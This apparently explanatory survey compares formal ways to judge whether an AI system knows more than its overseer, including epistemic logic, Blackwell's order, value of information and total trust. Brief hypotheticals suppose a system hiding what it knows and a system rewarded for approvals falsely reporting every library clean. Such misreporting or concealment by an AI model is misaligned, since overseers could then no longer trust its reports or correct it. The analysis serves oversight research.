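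*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) compares two agents on one statement at a time. In its logic, agents can understand why a statement is true at different levels. An agent reaches a given level if one explanation of at least that grade is available to it in every world it cannot rule out. A child, a student and a researcher may all know that the Earth orbits the Sun but understand why at three different levels. Whoever builds the model has to set the grades, and Wei describes the numbers as an idealisation.

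By this definition, one agent understands a fact better than another only if the other also knows the fact. The definition could describe an overseer and a system that both know a library is compromised but differ in how well they can explain it. If the overseer doesn't know the library is compromised, the system doesn't count as understanding the problem better.

All three standards of knowledge assume logical omniscience: an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An overseer who has the source code of a compromised library therefore counts as knowing that it is compromised, because the code rules out every world in which the library is clean. The system then has no lead, however well disguised the malicious lines are. Moving from S5 to S4 or KT doesn't remove this assumption, because those standards relax only introspection. The remedies logicians have proposed for omniscience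 require a different model of knowledge.

The comparison also leaves out false beliefs. The system misled by the maintainer's holiday login counts as knowing more than the overseer, even though the system's estimate is worse.

Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi (2011), in *Reasoning about local properties in modal logic*, take a step towards including belief. They add a symbol that, in one application, marks worlds where all of an agent's beliefs are correct. One can then state that if all of John's beliefs are correct, so are all of Mary's. This compares their reliability, but if even one of John's beliefs is false, the statement implies nothing about Mary's.

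The definition also cannot describe a party that wrongly believes it knows more than another. Baltag and Smets plan to add belief to their logic to model this mistake, which psychologists call illusory superiority. They also want to model groups that know the most but make others believe they know less. Both cases matter for oversight, since an overconfident overseer has no reason to look for what it has missed, and a system could conceal what it knows.

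The relation doesn't measure how much more one party knows than the other. A system that knows everything the overseer knows is ahead in the same sense whether it also knows the state of the library or the maintainer's birthday.

Baltag and Smets (2026), in *The Logic of Data Access and Data Exchanges*, add a numerical measure of what an agent knows about a single quantity. They write |x|_A ≤ N when A can narrow the value of x to at most N possibilities. In their example, Alice and Bob each see a whole number, and both know the numbers are consecutive. Alice has 2 and Bob has 3. Alice can narrow Bob's number to 1 or 3, and Bob can narrow hers to 2 or 4, so each has a count of two.

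The counts can fall even if neither reveals a number. Asked whether they know each other's number, both answer "I don't know". They learn from this that neither has 0, since someone with 0 would know that the other had 1. When both give the same answer again, they learn that neither has 1. Alice can now infer that Bob has 3, so her count falls to one. Bob still cannot tell whether she has 2 or 4.

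Counting the answers each party has not ruled out measures the gap on a chosen question. If exactly one of ten software libraries is compromised, and the overseer has narrowed it down to five while the system knows which one it is, the counts are five and one. But the overseer's count is five whether all five libraries are equally likely to be compromised or one of them almost certainly is. It is also the same whether a wrong guess would waste an hour's work or bring down a hospital's computers.

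## Measuring the advantage by its value for decisions

Decision theory measures information by how much it improves a decision, so it takes account of both probabilities and stakes. It compares signals. A signal is anything a party observes whose probabilities depend on the state of the world, such as a blood test for a disease or a scan of a software library.

### Signals that are better for every decision

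Suppose that one inspection of a library always gives the right answer, while a cheaper one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the library's condition. Anyone who has the first result can imitate the second by reversing it with a probability of 10%. The second signal is then a garbling of the first, which means a copy degraded by random noise. For signals with finitely many possible results, q is a garbling of p if there is some K such that, for every state ω and result t:

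q(t | ω) = Σ_s K(t | s) × p(s | ω)

Here p(s | ω) is the probability that the first signal shows s in state ω, and K(t | s) is the probability that the noise turns s into t. K cannot depend on ω, because whoever adds the noise does not know the state. According to *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017), the easiest way to test whether one signal is a garbling of another is to check whether this equation has a solution.

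In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning a version of it with noise added. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) defines a decision problem as a prior, the available actions and their payoffs. If the second signal is a garbling of the first, someone with the first can do at least as well by adding the noise and then doing whatever the holder of the second would do.

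For the other half, suppose q is not a garbling of p. Someone with q can then announce q's result with the right probabilities in every state, which is impossible with p. The patterns of action that p allows form a convex set, meaning that any random mixture of two of them is also in the set, so some payoffs reward q's pattern more than any of p's.

Blackwell's comparison avoids some difficulties of epistemic logic. The overseer's knowledge of unrelated facts, such as what they had for breakfast, doesn't affect the comparison if the state concerns only the library. A system that knows the library's condition also has a better signal than an overseer with an unreliable scanner, even if the system doesn't know what the scanner showed. In epistemic logic, that gap in the system's knowledge could make the two incomparable. But Blackwell compares sources of information before anyone sees a result,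 so his theorem doesn't show who knows more on a particular occasion.

Many pairs of signals can't be ranked. Suppose a strict scanner flags every compromised library but also 25% of clean ones, while a lenient scanner flags 75% of compromised libraries and no clean ones. Neither is a garbling of the other. Someone with the strict scanner could match the lenient one's lack of false alarms only by dropping every flag, since any flagged library might be clean, and would then catch nothing. Someone with the lenient scanner would have to flag every library, including all the clean ones, to catch every compromised library as the strict one does.

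By Blackwell's theorem, each scanner must be better for some decision. In the patch example, where 1% of libraries are compromised and withholding a harmless patch costs 5 units, the ranking depends on the cost of releasing a compromised one. The table gives the lowest expected loss per patch, assuming that the logic is sound:

| | Compromised release costs 1,000 | Compromised release costs 100 |
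|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 4.95 | 1.00 |
| Strict scanner | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Lenient scanner | 2.50 | 0.25 |

At the lower cost, the strict scanner is useless. Only 3.9% of the libraries it flags are compromised, so the overseer does better by releasing even those.

Considering fewer decisions makes more signals comparable. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which covers only decisions where states and actions are both ordered and higher actions are more valuable in higher states. An example is a doctor choosing a dose according to the severity of a disease. This restriction doesn't make the two scanners comparable, because the patch decision has that form at both costs.

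An overseer could also keep both scanners and choose one after learning the costs. Wang studies sets of signals used in this way. Such a set is at least as good as another signal in every decision exactly when some lottery over the set is at least as informative as that signal in Blackwell's sense. The lottery picks a signal from the set with the same odds for every decision, and it reveals both which signal it picked and that signal's result.

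### How far one signal falls short of another

The statistician Lucien Le Cam replaced the yes-or-no question about garbling with a number. The deficiency of p relative to q is the smallest error with which someone who has p can imitate q. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, gives the definition, which in the notation above is:

δ(p, q) = min over K of [max over ω of ‖Kp(ω) − q(ω)‖]

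Kp is the signal that results from garbling p with K. The double bars stand for total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. The deficiency is zero if q is a garbling of p.

The best way to imitate the lenient scanner with the strict one is to keep a random 60% of the strict scanner's flags. The imitation then flags 60% of compromised libraries instead of 75%, and 15% of clean ones instead of none. It is off by 15 percentage points in both states, so the deficiency is 0.15. Keeping more flags would increase the error for clean libraries, and keeping fewer would increase it for compromised ones.

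The deficiency is also 0.15 in the other direction, but the two directions often differ. For example, a perfect inspection has a deficiency of 0 relative to the strict scanner, while the strict scanner has a deficiency of 0.2 relative to a perfect inspection.

Le Cam proved that deficiency limits the extra loss in any decision. If losses range from 0 to 1, every decision rule that uses the lenient scanner has a counterpart that uses the strict one and whose expected loss is at most 0.15 higher in each state. Wang proves a corresponding result for sets of signals, where the deficiency equals the largest possible shortfall in expected payoff.

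Because this limit must hold for all decisions, it can be very loose for any one of them. Losses in the patch example go up to 1,000, so a deficiency of 0.15 allows a gap of 150 units. With these losses, the lenient scanner is only 1.26 units worse than the strict one. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) describes weighted versions of deficiency for a fixed prior. Averaging the imitation error over the 1% prior, instead of taking the worst state, lowers the limit on the lenient scanner's disadvantage to 1.9 units.

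Mariucci notes that exact calculations of deficiency are rare. The calculation is easy for the scanners because each has two results and the library has two states. For an AI system that writes free text, it would require the probability of every possible output in every relevant state.

### The value of information in one decision

An overseer usually cares about a few decisions, not all possible ones. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal S for a single decision:

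v(S) = min_d E[L(Y, d)] − min_δ E[L(Y, δ(S))]

Y is the true state and L(Y, d) is the loss from decision d in that state. The first term is the lowest expected loss for someone who makes the same decision whatever the state. The second is the lowest expected loss for someone who uses a rule δ to choose a decision for each result of the signal. The value is therefore how much the signal reduces expected loss when used optimally. It is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the signal.

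In the patch example, the best choice for an overseer who has found the logic sound is to withhold the patch, which has an expected loss of 4.95. Someone who also knows the state of the library can release clean patches and withhold compromised ones, with no loss. The system's extra fact is therefore worth 4.95 units per patch. If the loss from releasing a compromised patch were only 100, the overseer's best choice would be to release every patch, with an expected loss of 1, so the same fact would be worth 1 unit.

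Information theory measures the fact differently. The uncertainty about a library that has a 1% chance of being compromised is −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.08 bits. This number depends only on the probabilities and not on the costs:

| Chance of compromise | Cost of a compromised release | Information in bits | Value in units of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.08 | 4.95 |
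| 1% | 100 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

In the last row, the system's knowledge contains about twelve times as many bits as in the first but is worth about half as much. When half of all libraries are compromised, withholding every patch is a fairly good policy even without that knowledge, because it wastes fewer harmless patches.

Bits measure the value of information for one particular task, which is forecasting under a rule called log loss. A forecaster states a probability for each outcome and receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability they gave to the true one. Amin and colleagues show that under this rule, v(S) equals the mutual information between the signal and the state. An overseer who always forecasts a 1% chance of compromise receives an average penalty of 0.08, and a system that knows the answer receives none. A lead in bits is therefore an advantage at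 forecasting under log loss, and it may be worth much more or much less when someone has to decide about a release.

Valuing information "when used optimally" again assumes logical omniscience, so the library's source code is worth the full 4.95 units even to an overseer who can't spot the malicious lines. Only measures of usable information, which limit how much computation a party can do, avoid this problem.

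### The net lead and what each side lacks

An overseer who already knows something needs to know what the system would add. Let H be the human's signal and A the AI's. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of the AI's information as

v(A|H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

where v(A, H) is the value of having both signals. The same definition with the letters exchanged gives v(H|A), which is what the human's information would add to the AI's. Subtracting one from the other removes the joint value:

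v(A|H) − v(H|A) = [v(A, H) − v(H)] − [v(A, H) − v(A)] = v(A) − v(H)

The right-hand side is the AI's net lead in this decision, which the left-hand side expresses as the difference between what the human lacks and what the AI lacks. A net lead of zero may mean that both know the same things, or that each knows a lot that would help the other.

In the patch example, v(A|H) is 4.95 and v(H|A) is 0, so the whole gap is on the overseer's side. The file-deletion game is different. Its average payoff was 1 for a person who knew only the version of the operating system, and 2 with both facts. With no information, the best policy is to run the code every time, for an average of 0.5, and knowing only which version the code suits can't raise this. Measured as gains over 0.5, the values are:

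| Information | Value |
|---|---|
| Person's alone, v(H) | 0.5 |
| Assistant's alone, v(A) | 0 |
| Both, v(A, H) | 1.5 |
| What the assistant adds, v(A\|H) | 1 |
| What the person adds, v(H\|A) | 1.5 |

The person has a net lead of 0.5, yet the assistant's knowledge, which is worthless alone, is worth 1 to the person.

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler case. Two parties each see one random bit, and the state is whether the bits differ. Either bit alone gives no information about the state, but the two together determine it.

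Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio v(A|H)/v(A) can take any value from zero upwards. It is close to zero when an AI mainly summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read. It can be very large for a rare disease. Suppose 0.1% of patients have the disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't, with independent errors. A patient with one flag has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, and a patient with two has an 83.1% chance. If treatment is worthwhile only when that chance is above 50%, the doctor's flags and the AI's flags are useful only in combination.

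A benchmark score is closer to v(A) than to v(A|H). A new version of a system can score higher because it has become better at things its overseer already knew, in which case the overseer gains nothing from the improvement.

### How a useful signal can make decisions worse

Real people may fall well short of using an AI's advice optimally. Amin and colleagues show that, for a class of losses that includes squared error, the actual benefit of the advice equals v(A|H) minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty is larger than v(A|H), the person would have decided better without the advice.

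They study one kind of misuse in detail. In their model, a human and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity by averaging noisy cues, all equally informative. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has:

λ = (number of cues both have) / (number of cues the AI has)

A person who shows correlation neglect treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own, even though both rely partly on the same cues, and so counts the shared cues twice. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people combine information this way.

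Suppose the human has ten cues and the AI has five, four of which the human also has, so λ is 0.8. Suppose also that the prior is worth ten cues and the uncertainty under it is 1. Without the AI, the human's expected squared error is 0.5. Combining the two averages optimally would lower it to 0.493, because the AI has one new cue. A person who treats the averages as independent raises it to 0.528, so seeing the AI's informative estimate makes this person's decision worse.

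In this model, advice always helps a person with correlation neglect if λ is below one half. If λ is above one half, advice helps only if the AI's precision is greater than (2λ − 1) times the combined precision of the prior and the human's signal. In the example, this threshold is 0.6 × 20 = 12, so the AI would need more than twelve cues.

The model also implies that if an AI keeps improving and people keep neglecting correlation, the AI will eventually make better decisions alone than with a human. This assumes two things that an overseer cannot take for granted: that the AI's signal does not depend on what wins approval, and that its decisions minimise the human's losses.

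Valuable information can also go unused because a warning isn't credible. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors can detect the damage, but the operator can't see it and gives it a probability of 30%. Her expected payoff from letting the robot proceed is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she allows it to proceed.

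If she knew the state of the bracket, she would stop only the dangerous retrievals and expect 0.7 × 430 = 301. The robot's knowledge is therefore worth 252 to her, before deducting anything for communication. But the operator decides from her prior whether she would intervene, and doesn't treat a request for oversight as evidence of danger. A request wouldn't change her decision, so the robot doesn't make one, and the shelf collapses. Tong calculates that a credible request would gain the team 96 on average, after deducting 100 per request and allowing for the robot's uncertainty about what the operator values.

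### Testing whether one party has something to add

Whether one party has information that the other lacks is partly an empirical question, and comparing their accuracy doesn't settle it. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for whether experts use information that is missing from an algorithm's data. If they don't, then among cases with identical data, the experts' predictions should have no connection with the outcomes. The test has four steps:

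1. Form pairs of cases that are as similar as possible in the recorded data.
2. In each pair, swap the expert's two predictions with a probability of one half.
3. Repeat this many times to create a collection of shuffled datasets.
4. Compare the expert's actual error with the errors in the shuffled datasets.

If the actual error is lower than nearly all the others, the expert is probably using something that the data leave out.

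The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, where doctors decided whether to admit each one. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about a patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

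By this standard, the doctors were right in 55% of cases. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right in 60%, and it caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors. But the doctors had information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in only 2. The probability of the doctors doing this well by chance was below 0.001. Doctors can ask, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score omits.

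The test shows that a difference exists but doesn't measure its value. As a rough estimate from the same counts, swapping at random would add about 40 errors among these 2,000 patients, raising the error rate by about two percentage points.

For AI oversight, the test would have to be reversed to check whether the system's predictions contain information the overseer lacks. Alur and colleagues note that the recorded data can consist of only one party's prediction. An overseer could therefore pair cases they had judged the same and test whether the system's predictions still distinguish between them.

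Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extended the idea to cases that are only indistinguishable to a chosen class of algorithms. Within a group of such cases, no algorithm in the class makes predictions that vary much with the outcome. If a human's predictions do, the human is adding something the algorithms miss. They also proved that a simple formula based on the human's predictions then predicts more accurately within that group than every algorithm in the class, by a margin that grows with the square of the covariance between the human's predictions and the outcomes (a measure of how much the two vary together).

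One study compared how well radiologists and eight leading algorithms detected a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, their performance was statistically indistinguishable. But on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported a collapse. Within this group, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without a collapse, while the algorithms cleared none, and still recognised 84.0% of the real cases. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from better inference, not extra evidence.

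### Putting a number on what people miss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate a quantity very close to v(A|H). They use a person's decisions as the signal, rather than everything the person saw, because any information people use should show up as variation in what they decide. They calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with both the AI's predictions and the human decisions than with the human decisions alone. Under this measure, having the source code doesn't count as knowledge if the overseer can't spot the malicious lines in it.

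In one experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two so that people could not interpret them. One model used all six features, with some added noise, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%. However, the researchers also estimated how much each model could reduce the error that would remain after ideal use of people's own guesses. The first could reduce it by 4.61 percentage points, and the second by only 2.00.

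People's average error fell by almost the same amount with both models, 6.24 percentage points with the first and 5.96 with the second. The difference was larger when the display highlighted the features through which the AI added information that people lacked, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. These reductions can exceed the estimated values because people also corrected mistakes in how they used their own information, and the ideal baseline already excludes those mistakes.

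Guo and colleagues also analysed judgements by 5,524 people on whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information in the study, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's prediction before giving a final answer, their judgements still contained only about 30%, so they failed to use much of the information it offered.

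### When nobody knows the right answer

An objection to all of these estimates is that they compare predictions with known outcomes, which are missing where oversight is hardest. Overseers would have a much smaller problem if they could reliably find out afterwards which libraries were compromised. A malicious change may stay hidden for years, and an overseer who withholds a patch may never learn what it would have done. Even with perfect records, a 1% rate yields only one compromised library per hundred patches on average.

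One reply is to wait for later events, as the emergency-room study did. This works when the consequences arrive soon and are easy to recognise. But a decision may also change the outcome. For example, a doctor who admits a patient may prevent the emergency that would have justified the admission. Alur and colleagues say their test does not consider this possibility.

Researchers can also find a substitute for the truth. In the study of 500 X-rays, the correct diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists. This is a reasonable way to compare individual radiologists with algorithms, but it would hide any advantage an AI had over radiologists in general, because the AI's answer would count as a mistake if it noticed a sign of disease that the whole panel missed. Guo and colleagues avoided this in their X-ray analysis by using two kinds of blood test as the outcome. They found that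 radiologists' reports and AI predictions each added information to the other. The substitute must come from a source that doesn't share the overseer's blind spots, and for many tasks no such source is available.

A third option is to create cases with known answers. The house-price experiment did this by hiding the meaning of two features from people while keeping the true prices. An overseer could plant compromised libraries and see whether the system's reports improve decisions. The result would apply to real attacks only if the planted libraries resembled those used in real attacks and the system behaved the same way in both cases.

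An overseer can also put an upper bound on the value of the system's information without observing any outcomes. If a fraction p of libraries is compromised, full knowledge of each library's state is worth the smaller of 1,000p and 5(1 − p), which is at most about 4.98 units per patch for any p. An overseer who knows only the costs can therefore rule out spending more than that on a perfect inspection.

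But this limit assumes that the overseer would otherwise choose the best policy for the true rate. An overseer who believes the rate is 0.1% will release every patch. If the true rate is 5%, this policy loses 50 units per patch, and reliable reports from the system would prevent the entire loss. When there are no outcomes to correct such a mistake, the overseer has to judge the system using their own credences. The philosophical condition of total trust also starts from these credences.

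## Defining superiority by whose judgement one should defer to

A patient who can't read an X-ray usually accepts the radiologist's opinion of it. Some philosophers define a better judge by this kind of deference: B is a better judge of a question than A if A should adopt B's opinion once A learns it. Applying this definition requires only A's own credences, including those about what B believes, and not a list of truths or a record of outcomes.

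### Adopting an expert's credences

In the 1980s, Bas van Fraassen argued that people should defer in this way to their own future opinions. Someone who learned that they would be 70% confident of rain tomorrow should be 70% confident today. Haim Gaifman studied expert functions, which are assignments of probabilities that a person treats as authoritative, whoever or whatever they come from. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, group such principles under the name reflection:

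π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q), for every statement q

Here π stands for the overseer's credences and P for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be. The formula requires the overseer to adopt ρ on learning that the expert's credences are ρ.

If the expert is certain of its own credences, an overseer satisfies reflection exactly when they would be content to let the expert make every decision for them, provided it shared their goals.

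### Experts that are unsure of their own credences

Reflection fails in a simple case from Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. There are two possible states, a and b, and the expert's credences depend on which is actual:

| Actual state | Expert's credence in a | Expert's credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 |

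The overseer knows this table and gives each state a credence of 0.5. If they learn that the expert's credence in a is 0.8, they can infer that the state is a, since in b it would have been 0.1, so their own credence in a should rise to 1. This violates Reflection, which requires a credence of 0.8, even though the expert's credence is closer to the truth than the overseer's initial 0.5 in both states.

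The expert can't make the same inference because it doesn't know its own credences. When the state is a, it gives a credence of 0.2 to b, and if the state were b, its credence in a would be 0.1. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest. They point out that nobody can satisfy reflection towards an expert they think might be modest, because anyone who learns the expert's credences becomes certain of what they are, while a modest expert is uncertain of its own credences.

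Modesty is common enough to matter. A person who has reasoned well from ambiguous evidence may still doubt their reasoning, and an AI system with incomplete access to its own workings may misjudge its own confidence.

A popular repair, New Reflection, requires the overseer to adopt the credences that the expert would have if it learned its own credences. In the example, this correctly makes the overseer certain. But Dorst and colleagues show that the repair is too weak. Suppose that the expert's credence in a is 0.2 when a is actual and 0.8 when b is, so that it always favours the wrong state. The overseer still counts as deferring to this expert under New Reflection, because an expert that learned its own credences would then know which state is actual.

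### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between these two. The overseer totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

where E(X) is the expert's estimate of X and E_π is the overseer's expectation. On learning that the expert expects X to be at least t, the overseer also expects it to be at least t.

The expert in the table passes. Suppose a ticket pays 10 in state a and nothing in state b, and the expert values it at 8 in a and at 1 in b. An overseer who learns that the expert's estimate is at least 8 knows that the state is a and values the ticket at 10. An overseer who learns only that the estimate is at least 1 has learned nothing and values the ticket at 5. In both cases the overseer's estimate is above the threshold, though it doesn't match the expert's.

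The central theorem of *Deference Done Better* is that an overseer totally trusts an expert exactly when, for every decision problem, the overseer expects the expert's choice to do at least as well as any option the overseer could pick alone. The theorem assumes that the expert chooses according to the overseer's payoffs.

The proof is short when there are only two options. Let X be the payoff of the first option minus the payoff of the second. Leaving ties aside, the expert picks the first option when its estimate of X is above zero. By total trust, the overseer also expects X to be at least zero in those cases, so they have no objection to the choice. The same holds when the expert picks the second option. With more options, the proof is longer.

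For the other half of the theorem, suppose total trust fails. For example, the expert might sometimes value an asset at 100 when the overseer, on learning this, would value it at only 80. Given a choice between the asset and a fixed 99, the expert takes the asset whenever it values the asset at 100, but the overseer would prefer the 99 in those cases.

Herrmann and colleagues consider a choice between two bets, using the expert in the table. One bet pays 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and the other does the reverse. The overseer considers the states equally likely, so it expects 0 from either bet. In state a, the expert expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from betting on a, so it bets on a. In state b, it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from betting on b, so it bets on b. The expert picks the winning bet in both states, so the overseer expects 1 from delegating and 0 from choosing alone.

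An overseer can trust all of an expert's probabilities without trusting its estimates of other quantities, such as the payoff of a gamble. Dorst had conjectured something close to the opposite in earlier work, but he and his colleagues then found a counterexample with three states. The overseer's credences in the states are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and they trust the expert's probability for every statement, including probabilities conditional on other statements. A gamble pays 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The overseer expects to lose 0.26 on it, but the expert expects to gain at least 0.3 whichever state is actual, so it would always accept.

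### When the expert has different goals

The theorem about delegation does not cover an expert with different goals. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get 0. She would open it on her own, for an average of 2. Bob knows more, because he has seen one of the two amounts not in the box. But his payoff from opening it is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal probability.

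If Bob used his information to serve Alice, she would average 2.33 by deferring to him. Because he pursues his own payoffs, she averages 1.92, which is less than she gets by deciding alone. So she should decide for herself, even though he is better informed in every case.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that an overseer can rationally delegate every decision to a system only if the two would agree in the following sense. Whenever the overseer would strictly prefer one act to another after learning what the system believes and wants, the system must prefer it too. The proof appears in an extended version of the paper with the same title (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025). It assumes that the system is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that any two available acts can be combined into a third, which follows one in some states and the other in the rest.

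Suppose that, on learning the system's outlook, the overseer would prefer act x, but the system would choose y. Splicing isolates this disagreement by constructing a decision in which x and y differ only if the system has that outlook. The system is sure that it does, so it picks y, and the overseer expects to be worse off than with x. One disagreement therefore makes it a mistake to delegate everything, which is why the paper describes the requirement as near-perfect alignment.

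Delegating some decisions requires much less. Suppose the system in the patch example knows the state of every library but values each release 50 units more than the overseer does. It still releases the clean patches and withholds the compromised ones, because a compromised release causes a loss of 1,000 units. Delegating this decision saves the overseer the full 4.95 units per patch. Now suppose everybody knows a certain library is compromised, and releasing the patch would cause a loss of only 30 units. The system releases it, and the overseer loses 30 units.

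It can also be reasonable to delegate a limited set of decisions to an adviser with different beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a person who is 50% confident of rain and will be offered a bet at an unknown price x. The bet returns 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. The adviser's credence in rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4, and the person believes that it always rains when the credence is 0.6 and never when it is 0.4. Whatever the price, the person expects to do at least as well by letting the adviser decide as by deciding alone. Yet if the price were 0.9 and the person learned that the adviser's credence was 0.6, the person would want to accept the bet and the adviser would decline it. The adviser knows its own credences, so reflection can be too strong a condition on a single question even when nobody is modest.

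Delegation can also improve results for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Bob has access to two extra boxes that never lose money. His average payoff per box is 1.9, while hers is 0.67. Herrmann and colleagues call this an advantage in reach. An overseer who gets better results by delegating can't conclude from this alone that the system knows more.

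### Trusting what a system reports

Total trust is a condition on a system's credences, but an overseer usually sees only its reports. A system rewarded for getting patches approved may report that every library is clean, regardless of what it knows. The overseer could totally trust this system's beliefs if they could see them, but acting on its reports would mean releasing every patch, which is worse than withholding them all.

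The definition can handle this because P can stand for any set of probabilities, including those a system prints on a screen. The overseer has to ask separately whether they totally trust the system's beliefs, its reports and, if it acts alone, its choices. Even if the system has more information than the overseer, that gives them no reason to trust its reports unless something ties those reports to its beliefs. Its choices also depend on its goals.

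### Errors that an observer could predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, developed a related idea called epistemic efficiency. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if the observer cannot predict which way the agent's estimates will be wrong.

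An efficient agent can still make large errors. For example, a superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But according to the entry, people should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because any reasoning that would let them predict this should also be available to the superintelligence, which could then correct the estimate. The entry compares this with the prices of heavily traded shares, which may turn out to be badly wrong although hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

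The entry also defines an agent as instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it picks. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player. If the program makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that they have missed something. Because the goals are the agent's, instrumental efficiency gives the observer no reason to be pleased with the outcome.

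The relationship between epistemic efficiency and total trust depends on when the observer makes the prediction. If they make it before seeing the agent's estimate, efficiency requires their own expectation to equal the average of the estimates they think the agent might give. Dorst and colleagues show that this condition neither implies total trust nor follows from it. The expert in the table has an average credence in a of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, while the overseer's is 0.5. The overseer can therefore predict that the expert will lean slightly too far towards b, but should still let it make every decision. The expert that always favours the wrong state has an average credence of 0.5, so it shows no predictable bias, but delegating to it would lead to bad decisions.

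If the observer may instead look at the estimate first, efficiency requires them to expect e on learning that the agent's estimate is e. This implies total trust, because an observer who agrees with each estimate of at least t must also expect at least t on learning only that the estimate is at least t. But the requirement is close to reflection and is too strong for the same reason. The expert in the table fails it, since anyone who sees a credence of 0.8 in a can tell that it is too low.

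Yudkowsky argues that a capable agent would correct any predictable error. This assumes that the agent has the observer's information and knows its own estimates. An overseer who knows something the system doesn't, such as how their company works, may be able to predict the system's errors on that subject, however capable it is in general.

The Alignment Research Center has tried to formalise a similar principle for procedures that estimate mathematical quantities from a set of arguments. In *Research update*, the estimator is also the observer, and given the same arguments, it should estimate its own error to be zero. The modest expert in the table also breaks this rule. In state a, its credence in a is 0.8, but it expects that credence to be only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

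A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that few arguments about AI safety depend on efficiency. In the commenter's view, people usually worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and the safety problem doesn't change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. According to a reply on the same page, efficiency is indeed often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but it is a quick answer to anyone who claims that a very capable AI will believe something for a reason that a person can see is bad. An overseer can use efficiency this way within a narrow domain, but it doesn't help them compare themselves with a system that is ahead on some questions and behind on others.

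### The same system seen by two overseers

Total trust depends on both the overseer and the expert. When there are two states and the overseer thinks both possible, total trust holds if the expert's credence in a is higher when a is actual and the overseer's credence in a lies between the expert's two possible credences. For the expert in the table, the overseer's credence can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

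Let state a be that a library is compromised and b that it is clean. An overseer whose prior for a compromise is 50% totally trusts a system with these credences. An overseer whose prior is 1% does not, because they know in advance that the system's credence in a compromise will be at least 10%.

The second overseer is right to keep the decision, given what they believe. Suppose that releasing a compromised patch causes a loss of 100 and withholding a harmless one causes a loss of 5. Withholding a patch is then the better choice if its chance of being compromised is above about 4.8%. The system's credence is never below 10%, so it would withhold every patch. The overseer expects a loss of 4.95 from withholding everything, but only 1 from releasing everything.

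But this overseer should be eager to know the system's credences. The library is compromised whenever the credence is 0.8 and clean whenever it is 0.1, so reading the credence would reduce the loss to zero. In Blackwell's terms, the system's credence is a perfect signal, even though this overseer should not adopt the system's judgement.

Two overseers can reach opposite verdicts on the same system, so total trust depends on the overseer as well as the system. A defender may answer that someone deciding whether to delegate can only act on their own credences. This is a good defence of total trust as a guide to delegation, but a weaker defence of it as a definition of who knows more, because the system has the same information whichever overseer is judging it.

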